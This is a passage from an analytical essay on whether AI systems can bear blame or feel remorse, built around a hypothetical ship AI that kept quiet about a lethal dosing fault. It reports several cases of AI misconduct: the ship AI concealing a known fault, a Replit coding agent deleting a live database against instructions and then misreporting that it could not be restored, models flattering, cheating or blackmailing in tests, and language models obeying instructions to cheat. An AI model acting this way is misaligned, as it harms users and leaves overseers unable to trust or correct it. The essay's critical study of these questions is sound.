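2. They trace it back to the events and omissions that caused it, using the NESS test. These include the lost connection, the missing command and the poor maintenance of the cameras.
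3. They connect each of these to the people, institutions or AI systems that caused it, such as the communications provider, the shipowner and the regulators.
4. They add the tasks and duties that came with each role, and then ask about liability and moral responsibility.

The operator was a cause of the collision, because a command from her would have prevented it. But she did not choose to withhold the command, so she does not seem morally responsible unless she could have raised the alarm in some other way. The cameras are a more promising line of inquiry, because anyone could foresee that salt would blind them and people controlled their maintenance. Porter and colleagues ask whether the owner inspected them properly, whether the manufacturer considered sea water, and whether the maintenance staff were careless or under pressure to save money. Their analysis identifies people to question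 but does not reach a verdict.

The formal definitions would give quicker answers, but their answers differ. If the avoidance system works whenever its cameras are clean, the shipowner could have guaranteed safety by cleaning them and is therefore counterfactually responsible. The communications provider is not, because the operator might have failed to act even with a working connection. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives both the shipowner and the provider a degree of responsibility of 1, since the operator was in fact ready to steer away. A court would want to know whether the provider had promised a reliable connection and whether the storm was too severe for any provider to cope with, but neither method takes these facts into account.

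Porter and colleagues put a star beside anything an AI system does or fails to do, to show that investigators must trace questions of blame and liability back to the people who built, used or regulated it. In the dosing-unit case, the AI's silence between days 2 and 5 would have a star, and the inquiry would move on to the AI's makers and the shipping company. This is useful advice for an investigator, but it isn't evidence that the AI was blameless. Porter and colleagues assume that AI systems are not moral agents, while the formulas cover any AI that someone lists among the agents, so neither approach can settle whether an AI belongs on that list.

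## Whether a machine can feel remorse

A formula can assign the ship's AI a high degree of blame for the death on day 4 whether or not the AI cares that a passenger died. Some philosophers think this leaves out something essential. Björnsson and Hess explain in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017) that people who blame someone also expect him to hold himself responsible, normally by feeling guilty. If only an agent capable of guilt can be fully to blame, an inquiry can't find the AI fully to blame without first deciding whether it can feel guilt, or whether something other than feeling would be enough.

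### Regret, agent-regret, guilt and remorse

*Regret* is the wish that something had gone differently. Anyone can regret the deaths on the ship, including a stranger who reads about them years later. In his essay "Moral Luck" (1976), the philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term *agent-regret* for a feeling that only someone who took part can have. His example, like Kiener's, is a lorry driver who blamelessly runs over a child. The driver feels differently from any bystander because he ran over the child. His friends are right to tell him that he is not to blame, but Williams thought we would have doubts about a driver who agreed too readily.

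*Guilt* adds the judgement that one has done wrong. According to Emotion Researcher's *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Guilt*, people who describe their guilt in studies usually name particular actions that broke an accepted standard and for which they take responsibility. Shame concerns the whole person, as in an example that Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) take from the philosopher Richard Joyce in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, where someone feels guilty for having told a lie and ashamed of being a liar. They add that shame tends to make people hide, whereas guilt tends to make them repair the damage. Acquiring shame would therefore do little to improve an AI that keeps quiet about faults.

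*Remorse* resembles guilt but is directed at someone the agent has wronged, whereas a person can feel guilty for breaking a rule even when nobody was hurt. The *Star Trek* computer M-5 behaved more like a guilty agent than a remorseful one when it condemned itself for breaking the law against killing and then left the living undefended.

If the ship's AI could feel any of these emotions, agent-regret would suit the death on day 1, because the AI sent the order and had no reason not to. Guilt about that death would be mistaken but understandable. Remorse would suit the death on day 4, because the AI had known about the fault for two days.

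### The parts of remorse

Remorse combines a judgement, a feeling, a wish and a motive, and a machine might have some of these without the others.

| Part | What it would be for the death on day 4 | Could a system without experience have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a wrong as one's own | The AI judges that it ought to have stopped the unit and did not | Probably, though some philosophers deny that it would understand the judgement |
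| Painful feeling | The AI suffers when it considers what happened to the passenger | No |
| Wish to undo the wrong | The AI prefers a past in which it stopped the unit | Partly, since it can rank alternative pasts but cannot long for one |
| Motive to repair the wrong | The AI reports its delay and changes how it handles faults | Yes |

Recognising a wrong takes more than correcting an error. Suppose the AI estimated on day 3 that the fault was harmless, and the second death showed that it was lethal. If the AI then only raises its estimate of the danger, it has learned about the dosing unit but has not judged its own conduct. Cimpeanu and colleagues take from the psychologist Michael Tomasello the idea that guilt is a judgement about one's own earlier judgement, roughly "I thought at the time that this was right, and I no longer do." To meet that standard, the AI would have to find fault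 with its decision to wait, given what it knew at the time. This does not obviously require feeling, although Véliz, who thinks that only a being that has felt pain can understand harm, would say that the AI was using the word "wrong" without understanding it.

The wish to undo is difficult to isolate because nobody can change the past, so it can appear only as distress or as an attempt to make up for what happened. A program can compute what would have followed if it had stopped the unit on day 2, and engineers use this kind of reasoning to find bugs. A result that guides the program's next decision belongs with the motive to repair, but if the result changes nothing, it is hard to say in what sense the program wishes for anything.

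### Whether remorse has to hurt

Ordinary usage suggests that remorse is a kind of pain. Few people would call a woman remorseful if she admitted cheating a friend, repaid the money and never cheated again, but felt no pang about it. By this standard, nobody can show that an existing machine feels remorse, because there is no agreed test for whether a machine feels anything. Sparrow's argument about punishment has the same problem. Without a test, a court or a bereaved family could only guess whether a machine felt remorse, though the lack of one does not prove that machines feel nothing.

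Björnsson and Hess approach the problem by asking what guilt contributes to a moral agent, and whether anything else could contribute the same. Their subject is companies, which can act on plans that none of their employees endorse but presumably have no feelings of their own. They list six features of guilt:

1. a belief that one is to blame for something bad, because of ill will or a lack of proper regard;
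2. attention to that fact;
3. sadness and regret about it, perhaps with anger at oneself;
4. a readiness to hold oneself responsible, for instance by apologising, accepting harsh treatment and compensating the victims;
5. a readiness to change one's ways;
6. a sense that these reactions are appropriate, together with some tendency to have them directly and without calculating the advantages.

Some writers say a company has a "moral equivalent" of guilt when it is in a state with the features that moral agency requires. They leave open whether this is real guilt.

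Their example is Acme, an imaginary chemical manufacturer. A competitor, B-Corp, accuses it of polluting a river. Acme investigates, finds that the accusation may be true, and its board votes to adopt the position that Acme is responsible. It reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes and begins the expensive work of assessing the pollution. Its staff gradually become more careful. All this can happen without any individual employee believing that Acme did anything wrong. The consultant later discovers that B-Corp polluted the river, and Acme withdraws its apologies and becomes indignant. This helps the argument because it shows that Acme's contrition depended on a belief about its own responsibility. A company that was only managing its reputation might have calculated that it was cheaper to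 keep apologising.

Björnsson and Hess consider an objection, taken from the philosopher Paul Russell, that guilt might still do something policies cannot. Russell compares an agent without moral emotions to a person who cannot feel fear, who may know that a cliff is dangerous but is less moved by that knowledge than other people are. Guilt likewise supplies a motive that does not depend on the threat of sanctions, and it keeps attention on the victims when other business is pressing. Björnsson and Hess reply that a company can achieve both with the methods it uses to keep its staff interested in profit, such as promotions, penalties and training.

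This works for Acme partly because Acme is made up of people. Björnsson and Hess suggest that it might stay alert to moral problems by hiring people with a good practical understanding of responsibility and guilt, who presumably acquired that understanding by feeling guilty. Acme may therefore be relying on its members' feelings even when the members do not share its opinion about the river. An AI has no members to rely on, which is also a problem for List's comparison between machines and companies.

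Their reply to the claim that guilt must be painful is less successful. They argue that people who are angry with a wrongdoer want him to suffer because suffering is disruptive and he would rather avoid it. A company that changes its values also goes through a disruption it would rather avoid, because the new values conflict with its old habits. But replacing its accounting software would disrupt a company in a similar way, and the people living beside the river would be unlikely to feel satisfied on hearing that Acme had been through a difficult reorganisation.

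Björnsson and Hess do establish that if a company's plans and policies can amount to beliefs and desires, similar arrangements can amount to an equivalent of guilt. They recognise that some readers will take this as a reason to deny that companies have beliefs. In the ship case, their claim creates a problem for anyone who readily grants that the AI "knew" about the fault but insists that it could not be "sorry" in the same loose sense. Such a person could reasonably reply that guilt is essentially a feeling and knowledge is not, but would have to argue for that difference.

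On a more practical view, none of this matters as long as the AI reforms. Remorse in human wrongdoers is useful partly because it helps us predict what they will do. A parole board can't rerun a prisoner's life to see whether he would offend again, so it looks for signs that he is sorry. The shipping company could test a copy of its AI on a thousand simulated voyages, each with a different fault, which would be much better evidence than any display of feeling. But reform can be too narrow. An AI trained to report faults in dosing units immediately might still say nothing about a failing ventilator. It would be more likely to report the ventilator if it recognised what was wrong with its earlier silence, so the judgement involved in remorse has practical value even if the pain doesn't.

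### Remorse for what a subordinate did

People often feel bad about things that others did. Björnsson and Hess observe that members of a group can be ashamed of what the group has done even when they had no part in it. Goetze's idea of moral entanglement explains why parents apologise for a child. According to Williams, a person can feel agent-regret for other people's actions only if he sees himself as a participant in them. A supervisor is a participant if he gave the order, but not if he was on holiday.

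Remorse is harder to extend than regret, because it includes the judgement that one has wronged somebody. The ship's AI could regret that the dosing unit gave a lethal dose on day 4, but it could feel remorse only for its own failure to stop the unit or warn the crew. Regret about the dose leads to mending the unit, and remorse about the failure leads to changing the AI. If the AI announced on day 10 that it was deeply sorry for what the dosing unit had done, the statement might sound generous but would be evasive, because it would describe the AI's failure as the unit's.

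If the unit is part of the AI rather than a separate agent, remorse for the dose and remorse for the silence are nearly the same. A human subordinate can feel remorse, so when a nurse gives the wrong medicine, the head nurse can leave part of the apologising to her. The dosing unit can't apologise, and the family may look to the AI or the crew for all the contrition they receive. A supervisor of machines therefore has reason to say more than a supervisor of people would need to, but not to confess to something it did not do.

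### A guilt variable for military robots

Engineers have tried to build something like guilt into machines since at least 2009, when the roboticists Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam described an "ethical adaptor" for armed robots. The adaptor works after an attack that went worse than expected, whereas Arkin's earlier ethical governor vetoes forbidden attacks. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes the adaptor in detail.

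Before firing, the robot estimates the harm it will do to civilians, friendly troops and buildings. Afterwards it compares the estimate with what its sensors and people on the ground report. If the harm exceeds the estimate by more than a set amount, the robot adds to a running total called guilt. For robot i in situation j, the increase is:

Guiltᵢⱼ = aⱼ(βⱼ − θᵢ)

Here βⱼ is the power of the situation to induce guilt, θᵢ is the robot's guilt threshold, and aⱼ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the mission becomes more important. Arkin and colleagues adapted the formula from a psychological model of how likely a person is to feel guilty. To find βⱼ, the robot multiplies each kind of harm by a weight and adds the results, along with any criticism from its operators. Each civilian death has a weight of 1, civilian deaths beyond what the target justified have a weight of 50, and excessive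 damage to buildings has 25. Any death among friendly troops produces the maximum guilt at once.

In a simulated mission, an unmanned helicopter drops a guided bomb and expects to harm no civilians. The bomb kills two and badly damages a building. With a = 0.75 and the threshold left out of the sum, the guilt is:

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The total can only go up during a mission. The maximum for the mission is 100, but each class of weapon has its own limit, and the most destructive weapons have the lowest. A total of 57.75 is enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter attacks its next target with missiles and kills more civilians than predicted. The total then reaches the maximum, which disables all the helicopter's weapons until a human reviews the mission or overrides the adaptor.

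The two deaths themselves contribute 1.5 points, and the other 56.25 come from the robot's misjudging the damage. If it had predicted both deaths and the target had been important enough to justify them, they would have added 1.5 points at most. The same strike would produce 77 points on a mission of low importance and 38.5 on one of high importance. A remorseful soldier might well be more troubled by deaths he had not expected, but he would surely not consider the deaths themselves minor. Arkin and colleagues chose the weights arbitrarily for a demonstration, and someone could choose better ones. They write in a footnote that "guilt" refers to the variable and does not imply that the robot feels anything.

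The adaptor makes the robot less dangerous, which is its counterpart to the motive to repair, but it does not compensate anyone. It registers a wrong only in the sense that it reacts when a threshold is crossed. Arkin and colleagues planned for the robot to learn new prohibitions from a review after the mission, which would have been closer to moral learning, but they had not yet built that part.

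A fuse could still have saved a life on the ship. Suppose the AI had a similar variable, which rose when a passenger did much worse after treatment than predicted, and which gradually took away the AI's authority to order dangerous drugs. The death on day 1 alone might have made the AI ask the crew before ordering another such dose. The designers would have had to count harm done by the dosing unit towards the AI's total, because if each machine had its own total, the AI could have gone on giving orders with a total of zero.

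In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin later hoped to go further by adding compassion, empathy, sympathy and remorse, particularly to robots that look after children or old people. He also warned that artificial emotions encourage people to become attached to machines. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes his study of how moral emotions might help a robot choose between ethical theories that give different answers.

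### Guilt in evolutionary games

If guilt puts an agent at a disadvantage, agents without it should do better, so its existence is puzzling. Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues studied this puzzle in 2017 with simple software agents. Each agent has a counter that goes up whenever it does something it counts as wrong. When the counter reaches a threshold, the agent must relieve its guilt by taking a penalty, and it may also change its behaviour. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview by the same group, reports that agents that relieved their guilt regardless of how others behaved lost out to agents without guilt, and that cooperation flourished only when guilt was mutual.

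The agents play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version that Cimpeanu and colleagues use, each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Each pair plays ten rounds. Some agents never feel guilty, and others lose points (the guilt cost, γ) as soon as they defect. Among the guilt-prone agents, some change their behavior and some do not, and some feel guilty only if they see that their partner feels guilty too.

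A few pairings show why the partner's guilt matters. A guilt-prone agent that ignores its partner's feelings defects once, loses γ points to guilt and cooperates for the other nine rounds. Against a partner that always defects without guilt, it loses another 9 points in those rounds, while the partner gains 18. An agent that first checks whether its partner feels guilt finds none in this partner, feels none itself and keeps defecting, so both score 0. Two agents that check each other defect once, lose γ points each and then cooperate. If checking doesn't lower their scores, each ends with 9 − γ, which is more than two guiltless defectors would get as long as γ is below 9.

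Guilt also has a lower limit in this model, because it promotes cooperation only if it reduces an agent's payoff by at least as much as defecting increases it. An agent that feels guilty every time it defects, but defects anyway, earns 2 − γ per round against a partner that has reformed, whereas it would earn 1 by cooperating. If γ is less than 1, the agent earns more by defecting and feeling guilty than by cooperating.

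Checking on a partner may also have a cost, and the range of γ in which guilt can succeed shrinks quickly as that cost rises. In the conditions that Cimpeanu and colleagues derive, a checking cost of 0.5 narrows the range from 1–9 to about 1.06–3.5, and above a cost of 0.72 no value of γ works. Even within the range, agents that always cooperate can displace the guilt-prone ones, and guiltless defectors can then displace the cooperators.

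These figures apply when every agent can meet every other. Cimpeanu and colleagues also simulated 900 agents on a grid, each of which played only with its four neighbours and sometimes copied a neighbour that was scoring well. Guilt-prone agents that checked on their partners dominated there over most of the range from 1 to 8, provided checking lowered their score very little or not at all. In networks where a few agents had very many connections, even agents that felt guilty without checking could become common, because they formed clusters that protected them from defectors. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2025), the journal version, draws the same conclusions.

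It is debatable how much this has to do with guilt. The philosopher O'Connor points out in *Guilt, Games, and Evolution* that such games contain players, strategies and payoffs but no explicit representation of emotion. The agents lose points, and nothing in the model distinguishes guilt from a self-imposed fine. The model also shows only when such fines would survive among agents that copy successful neighbours. Developers choose how a commercial AI behaves, so they could give it guilt that lowers its payoff even where evolution would eliminate such guilt, or leave guilt out where evolution would favour it.

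The finding about guilt that carries no penalty is still relevant to real systems. An AI that could clear its record by writing an apology, without setting back any of its other goals, would resemble the agent that feels guilty every round and keeps defecting.

### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Researchers have to search a language model's internal activity for a representation of guilt, because no variable in it is labelled "guilt". Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, searched Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character experiences that emotion, and recorded the activity inside its network as it processed them. They then averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average for all the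 emotions, which left a pattern, or *vector*, characteristic of that emotion. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

The vector for "guilty" made the model more likely to produce words such as "guilt", "conscience" and "blamed". The vectors also responded to situations that did not name an emotion. To test for guilt, Sofroniew and colleagues used a message from someone who had forgotten his mother's birthday because he was at a party. In another test, a user reported taking a painkiller and feeling great. When the researchers changed only the dose, from safe to life-threatening, the vector for "terrified" became more active. The vectors therefore reflect the meaning of a situation and not just its vocabulary.

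They then changed the model's internal activity. They asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud old people, and turned its choices into ratings like those used for chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. They also report that the vectors affect how often the model flatters users, cheats on tasks to get a higher score, or resorts to blackmail in tests. An internal state that resembles an emotion concept therefore changes what the model does, not just the words it chooses, in roughly the direction one would expect in a person.

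Sofroniew and colleagues call these "functional emotions" but say that the results do not imply any subjective experience, that the mechanisms may be quite unlike human ones, and that similar methods could probably find vectors for hunger or physical soreness. They also did not find a lasting emotional state. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, whether the user's, the model's or a fictional character's. They trained a separate detector to find emotions that persist when a speaker is not expressing them. It worked well on dialogues like its training data, but on ordinary documents it picked out passages with little emotional content, so they did not rely on it. The model may still recover an emotion from earlier text when that emotion becomes relevant.

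That last result matters for remorse, which is about a particular past act and usually outlasts the conversation about it. Suppose investigators on the ship found that the "guilty" vector was very active while the AI wrote its account of day 4. They would know that the AI was using the concept of guilt, but it would probably use the same concept to write a short story about a guilty nurse. The vector also makes the word "shame" more likely, so it may not distinguish an agent that wants to repair the damage from one that wants to hide. It would be more informative to reduce the vector's activity and test whether the AI became less willing to report its own errors. If it did, something in the AI would be serving part of the function of guilt, whether or not the AI felt any pain.

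*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that even the word "functional" is too strong. In animals, an emotion reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas Claude's vectors only alter its output. The paper also argues that human emotions lack the uniform brain signatures that these vectors seem to have in the model, but this objection is fairly weak, since a different kind of system might do the same job in a tidier way. The point about reorganisation is more serious for remorse in particular. A person overcome by remorse finds it hard to think about anything else, and a vector that is active for one sentence and inactive in the next does not have that effect. Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford University, thinks it debatable whether such findings can teach us about emotion in brains, but sees in them a kind of psychiatric monitoring for language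 models. An operator could use that monitoring without settling what, if anything, the vectors feel like.

### Apologies from coding agents

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database, although he had told it not to change anything without permission. It then wrote that it had panicked and made a catastrophic error of judgement. In the same month, Google's Gemini command-line tool lost another user's files while rearranging folders, and described its own performance as gross incompetence.

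These apologies are weak evidence of remorse because the agents would probably have written them even without remorse. Language models learn from human writing, in which people who destroy someone's work usually apologise, and developers then train the models to play a helpful and considerate character. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary of the research on Claude, gives apologising for a mistake as an example of models behaving as if they had emotions. If an agent with remorse would apologise 99 times out of 100 and an agent without it 95 times, an apology would raise the odds that the agent is remorseful by only about 4 per cent.

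A chatbot also loses nothing by apologising, as the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock points out in Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?*. Rosenstock adds that a badly behaved AI could feign remorse and then offend again. A person who apologises usually risks something, such as losing a job or being sued, while a coding agent faces no comparable risk.

Lemkin's case gives further grounds for doubt. The agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded, so it had made a confident claim without checking. Its claim that it panicked deserves no more trust. Human readers find panic a natural explanation for the deletion, but the agent may have had no access to the real cause. It also could not ensure that it would do better, because writing an apology does not change a model, and the next session may start with no record of what happened. Replit could take steps to prevent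 a repeat, and it announced that it would separate the databases its agents use for development from live ones.

Developers also influence how their models talk about mistakes. Anthropic trains its models using *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character it wants them to have. The company wants Claude to own its mistakes and learn from them without tormenting itself, much as a mature adult would. Anthropic is uncertain whether Claude has "some kind of consciousness or moral status", and would rather Claude could express any emotions it may have than mask them. This is sensible guidance for a system that people depend on. An AI that dreaded its own errors might conceal them or, like the *Voyager* Doctor, become unable to work. But the more successful the training is, the less an outsider can infer from what Claude says, because a model trained to own its mistakes will do so whether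 or not it feels anything about them. Anthropic also notes that training a model on a narrow behaviour can have broader, unwelcome effects. For example, a model that learns a rigid rule about recommending professional help may come to see itself as something that puts covering itself first. Training a model to apologise after every error could easily have the same effect.

*Corporate Sincerity*, an article about companies accused of washing their reputations, offers a test that avoids the question of feeling. It counts a company as sincere when the values it means to express are guiding what it says. Investigators could apply this test to the ship's AI. They could give a copy of it a different faulty machine, a task it would finish sooner by keeping quiet about the fault, and no sign that anyone was watching. If the copy reported the fault at once, the concern for passengers in the AI's apology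 would count as sincere. If the copy waited three days, as the original did, the family could disregard the apology.

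## How people divide blame between humans, supervising machines and subordinates

The families of the dead passengers would blame someone even without proof that the AI could feel remorse. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on how people assign blame. Most ask volunteers to read a short story about a harm and give ratings. A few let volunteers take real money from one another, so that punishing someone has a cost.

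### Shifting punishment by delegating

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, had groups of four students in Zurich divide 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. Player A could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave 9 each to A and player B and 1 each to the other two players, the receivers. A could also let B choose between the same two splits. Then one receiver, chosen at random, could give up a point to take away up to seven points from the others.

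The main version had 144 students, half of them receivers. Before they knew what A and B had done, the receivers said how many points they would take away in each possible situation. The last two rows of the table come from separate versions with 132 and 144 students.

| Situation | Average loss for A | Average loss for B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
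| A delegated and B chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| A delegated to a die, which picked the unfair split | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| A could only be fair or delegate, and B chose the unfair split | 1.53 | 2.85 |

Delegating cut A's punishment for an unfair result by more than two-thirds. Many players seem to have expected this, because 56 per cent delegated when receivers could punish and only 17 per cent when they could not. Delegating also earned the most, with an expected 5.93 points compared with 4.80 for being fair and 4.73 for being unfair. When other students played ten rounds, receivers continued to punish delegators less, and the share of players who delegated rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five.

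Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a measure of how much each player raised the probability of the unfair split. Based on the players' choices, that probability was about 39 per cent at the start, 40 per cent after A delegated, and 100 per cent once B chose the unfair split. By this measure, A had about 2 per cent of the responsibility, yet A suffered a quarter of the two players' combined losses. The receivers may have expected people to choose differently, or they may have thought that A should have been fair. Under Jiang and Naumov's counterfactual definition, both players would be responsible, since each could have guaranteed the fair split.

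The dosing unit decides nothing, so it is more like the die than player B. That suggests people would let a supervisor shift only a little blame onto it. But using the die still reduced A's punishment by about a third, from the 4.64 points A received in that version for being unfair directly.

People can blame an intermediary who had no fair option. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) reports an experiment in which the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Receivers punished the intermediary more when the intermediary made this choice than when the first player chose one of those outcomes directly, and the first player gained by delegating. The extra punishment disappeared when the intermediary could only start a random draw. This gives some support to the worry about "moral crumple zones".

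These games are a good model of handing over a decision, but not of supervising whoever makes it. Player A does not learn what B is about to do and cannot overrule B, whereas the ship's AI knew about the danger by day 4 and could have stopped the unit.

### Blaming a machine that knew

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested whether what an agent knows affects blame as much for a machine as for a person. Each of 513 American volunteers read one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In some versions rain diluted the pollution until it was harmless, and in the others no rain came and many people fell seriously ill. The volunteers rated Jarvis's blame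 from 1 to 7.

What Jarvis knew had by far the largest effect on blame. It explained about 22 per cent of the variation that the other factors did not explain, while the difference between employee, company and robot explained about 4 per cent. The volunteers could also put "knew" in inverted commas or say that the robot merely had information, but they were no more likely to choose these cautious descriptions for the robot than for the employee.

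When people fell ill, volunteers blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. Oddly, they also blamed the robot less when its pollution made people ill than when it did no harm. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that a real injury makes people look for a human who can be held responsible. If they are right, people might blame the ship's AI less for the death on day 4 than for a near miss. However, the difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not, so it would be rash to rely on this prediction.

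Jarvis also did the harm himself, whereas the AI on day 4 failed to stop it. There is some evidence that people blame machines more than humans for failing to act. In earlier studies that Stuart and Kneer review, participants read about a runaway trolley that would kill several people unless a human or machine diverted it towards one person. They tended to blame humans more than machines for diverting it, and machines more than humans for doing nothing.

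*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) reports a similar tendency for advisers. Robot advisers received average blame of 5.3 for recommending inaction and 4.2 for recommending action, while human advisers received 3.4 and 3.3. The experiment gave strong evidence that people blamed robot advisers more overall, but it could not establish that the gap was really wider for inaction.

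### Humans who share control with a machine

*When Are Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Agents Faulted for Wrongdoing?* (Shank, DeSanti and Maninger, 2019) describes a study based on four real incidents, including one in which a chatbot posted hate speech. Depending on the version, an AI or a human decided alone, a human monitored the AI, or the AI made recommendations to a human. Participants found less fault with a human who monitored an AI than with one who decided alone or received a recommendation. The arrangement hardly affected how much they faulted the AI, and whenever the two worked together, they faulted the AI less than the human.

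The leniency towards monitors may offer the crew only a little comfort, because a monitor who misses an error is easier to forgive than one who hears about a lethal fault and waits. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a study closer to what happened on day 8, in which two drivers, each human or machine, shared control of a car that killed someone. When a human and a machine had both made mistakes, respondents were more likely to blame the human, whether that person was the main or secondary driver.

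*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes two experiments with 780 people about a hospital AI that wrongly gives a patient low priority, causing the patient's death. In the first, a nurse had to approve each decision, could step in when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. The difference between approving and stepping in, to which regulators and scholars pay great attention, barely affected the ratings of anyone involved. Removing all of the nurse's control changed her rating by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect, and changed those of the hospital's IT staff and board by more than 0.73. The AI's rating stayed about the same throughout.

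In the second experiment, some versions described a badly designed system that nobody properly understood and that did not respond to the reasons that mattered to the people in charge. Poor design increased the blame placed on the IT staff and the board but did not reduce the nurse's. The effect was small, explaining only 2 to 3 per cent of the variation. On the ship, evidence that the company had installed an AI it did not understand might therefore add to the company's blame without much reducing the blame on a crew that had a working switch.

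### Wanting to punish a machine

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which 3,315 Americans read about a harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a human, acting either alone or under human supervision. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants rated the machines' responsibility at 1.48 on average and the punishment they deserved at 1.42, compared with 2.34 and 2.41 for humans. Participants rated the machines' awareness of what they were doing at only 0.54.

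Those who judged a machine also rated what punishment would achieve, on a scale from −2 to 2. They doubted that it would satisfy the demand for retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from future offences (−0.75). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), without which a machine could not pay compensation. A smaller, representative sample of 244 people gave similar results.

Lima and colleagues see a contradiction in people wanting to punish machines but expecting punishment to fail. This may partly reflect disagreement between people, since those who had more faith in deterrence or retribution also wanted more punishment, and a significant number wanted none at all. There is little support in the data for another explanation, that people want to punish machines to reform them. Participants did think that machines could learn from their mistakes (0.55), but those who thought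 so most strongly were no more inclined to punish.

Participants also held a machine slightly more responsible when it acted alone than when a human supervised it. Supervision raised the responsibility they assigned to the human supervisor and lowered the blame they placed on other parties behind the machine, such as its manufacturer. On day 4, the AI was more or less acting alone, since nobody on the ship was checking what it did about faults.

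#### Where the blame goes when the law removes the machine

Courts cannot order an AI to pay, so jurors who blame one have to assign its share of the fault elsewhere. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked each of 199 American mock jurors to judge two of four invented cases. One was a fake kidnapping, made possible by a cloned voice and a husband who did not check the story. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself, and 36 per cent of them gave the AI a share. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

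Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 per cent of the judgements that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. Some of this movement could be mere arithmetic. If a juror gives the victim 45 per cent and the AI 10 per cent, spreading the AI's share over the others in proportion raises the victim's to 50 per cent, although the juror thinks no worse of the victim. The victim would get nothing in American states that deny compensation to a victim who bears half the fault.

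Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims recover full compensation from any company or person who carelessly deployed or used the AI. Telling jurors about such rules rarely changed how they divided the fault. The passengers who died had only taken their medicine, so on the ship the crew would be more likely to bear the AI's share. Compensation may also fail to satisfy everyone. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) points out that developers and users are easier to punish than an AI, but punishing them may not give people what they wanted from punishing the machine itself.

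### Delegating dishonesty to an AI

The prospect of avoiding blame can change what people ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, report thirteen experiments, published in *Nature*, on people who could profit from a lie. Participants watched ten die rolls in private and received one cent for each point they reported. In the first study, with 597 people, 95 per cent of those who made their own reports were honest. The others had to have a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

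- About 75 per cent were honest if they had to state which number the machine should report for each roll.
- About 50 per cent were honest if they chose a set of examples for the machine to learn from.
- About 15 per cent were honest if they turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the percentages among those who did were nearly the same. Köbis and colleagues argue that a vague instruction lets people benefit from a lie without spelling it out. This is plausible, but participants' answers to questions about their moral emotions showed no clear pattern.

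In a further study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and 975 others carried them out, as did four language models. People did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to, but the machines were more likely to obey. When the instruction was to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 79 per cent.

A second test used a game in which participants declared their earnings for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two games, humans carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95 per cent in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating more than a general reminder about fairness did, but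 usually did not stop it entirely. The stakes were small, and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

A shipping company could get a similar benefit from a vague goal. It might tell its AI to keep treatment on schedule and never have to tell it to keep quiet about faults. A human nurse given such an instruction might refuse. If machines fill every position below the company, there may be nobody to refuse, which seems a reason to expect more care from whoever sets the goal. The experiments measure cheating, so they do not show that the public would blame the company more.

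### When the AI gives the instructions

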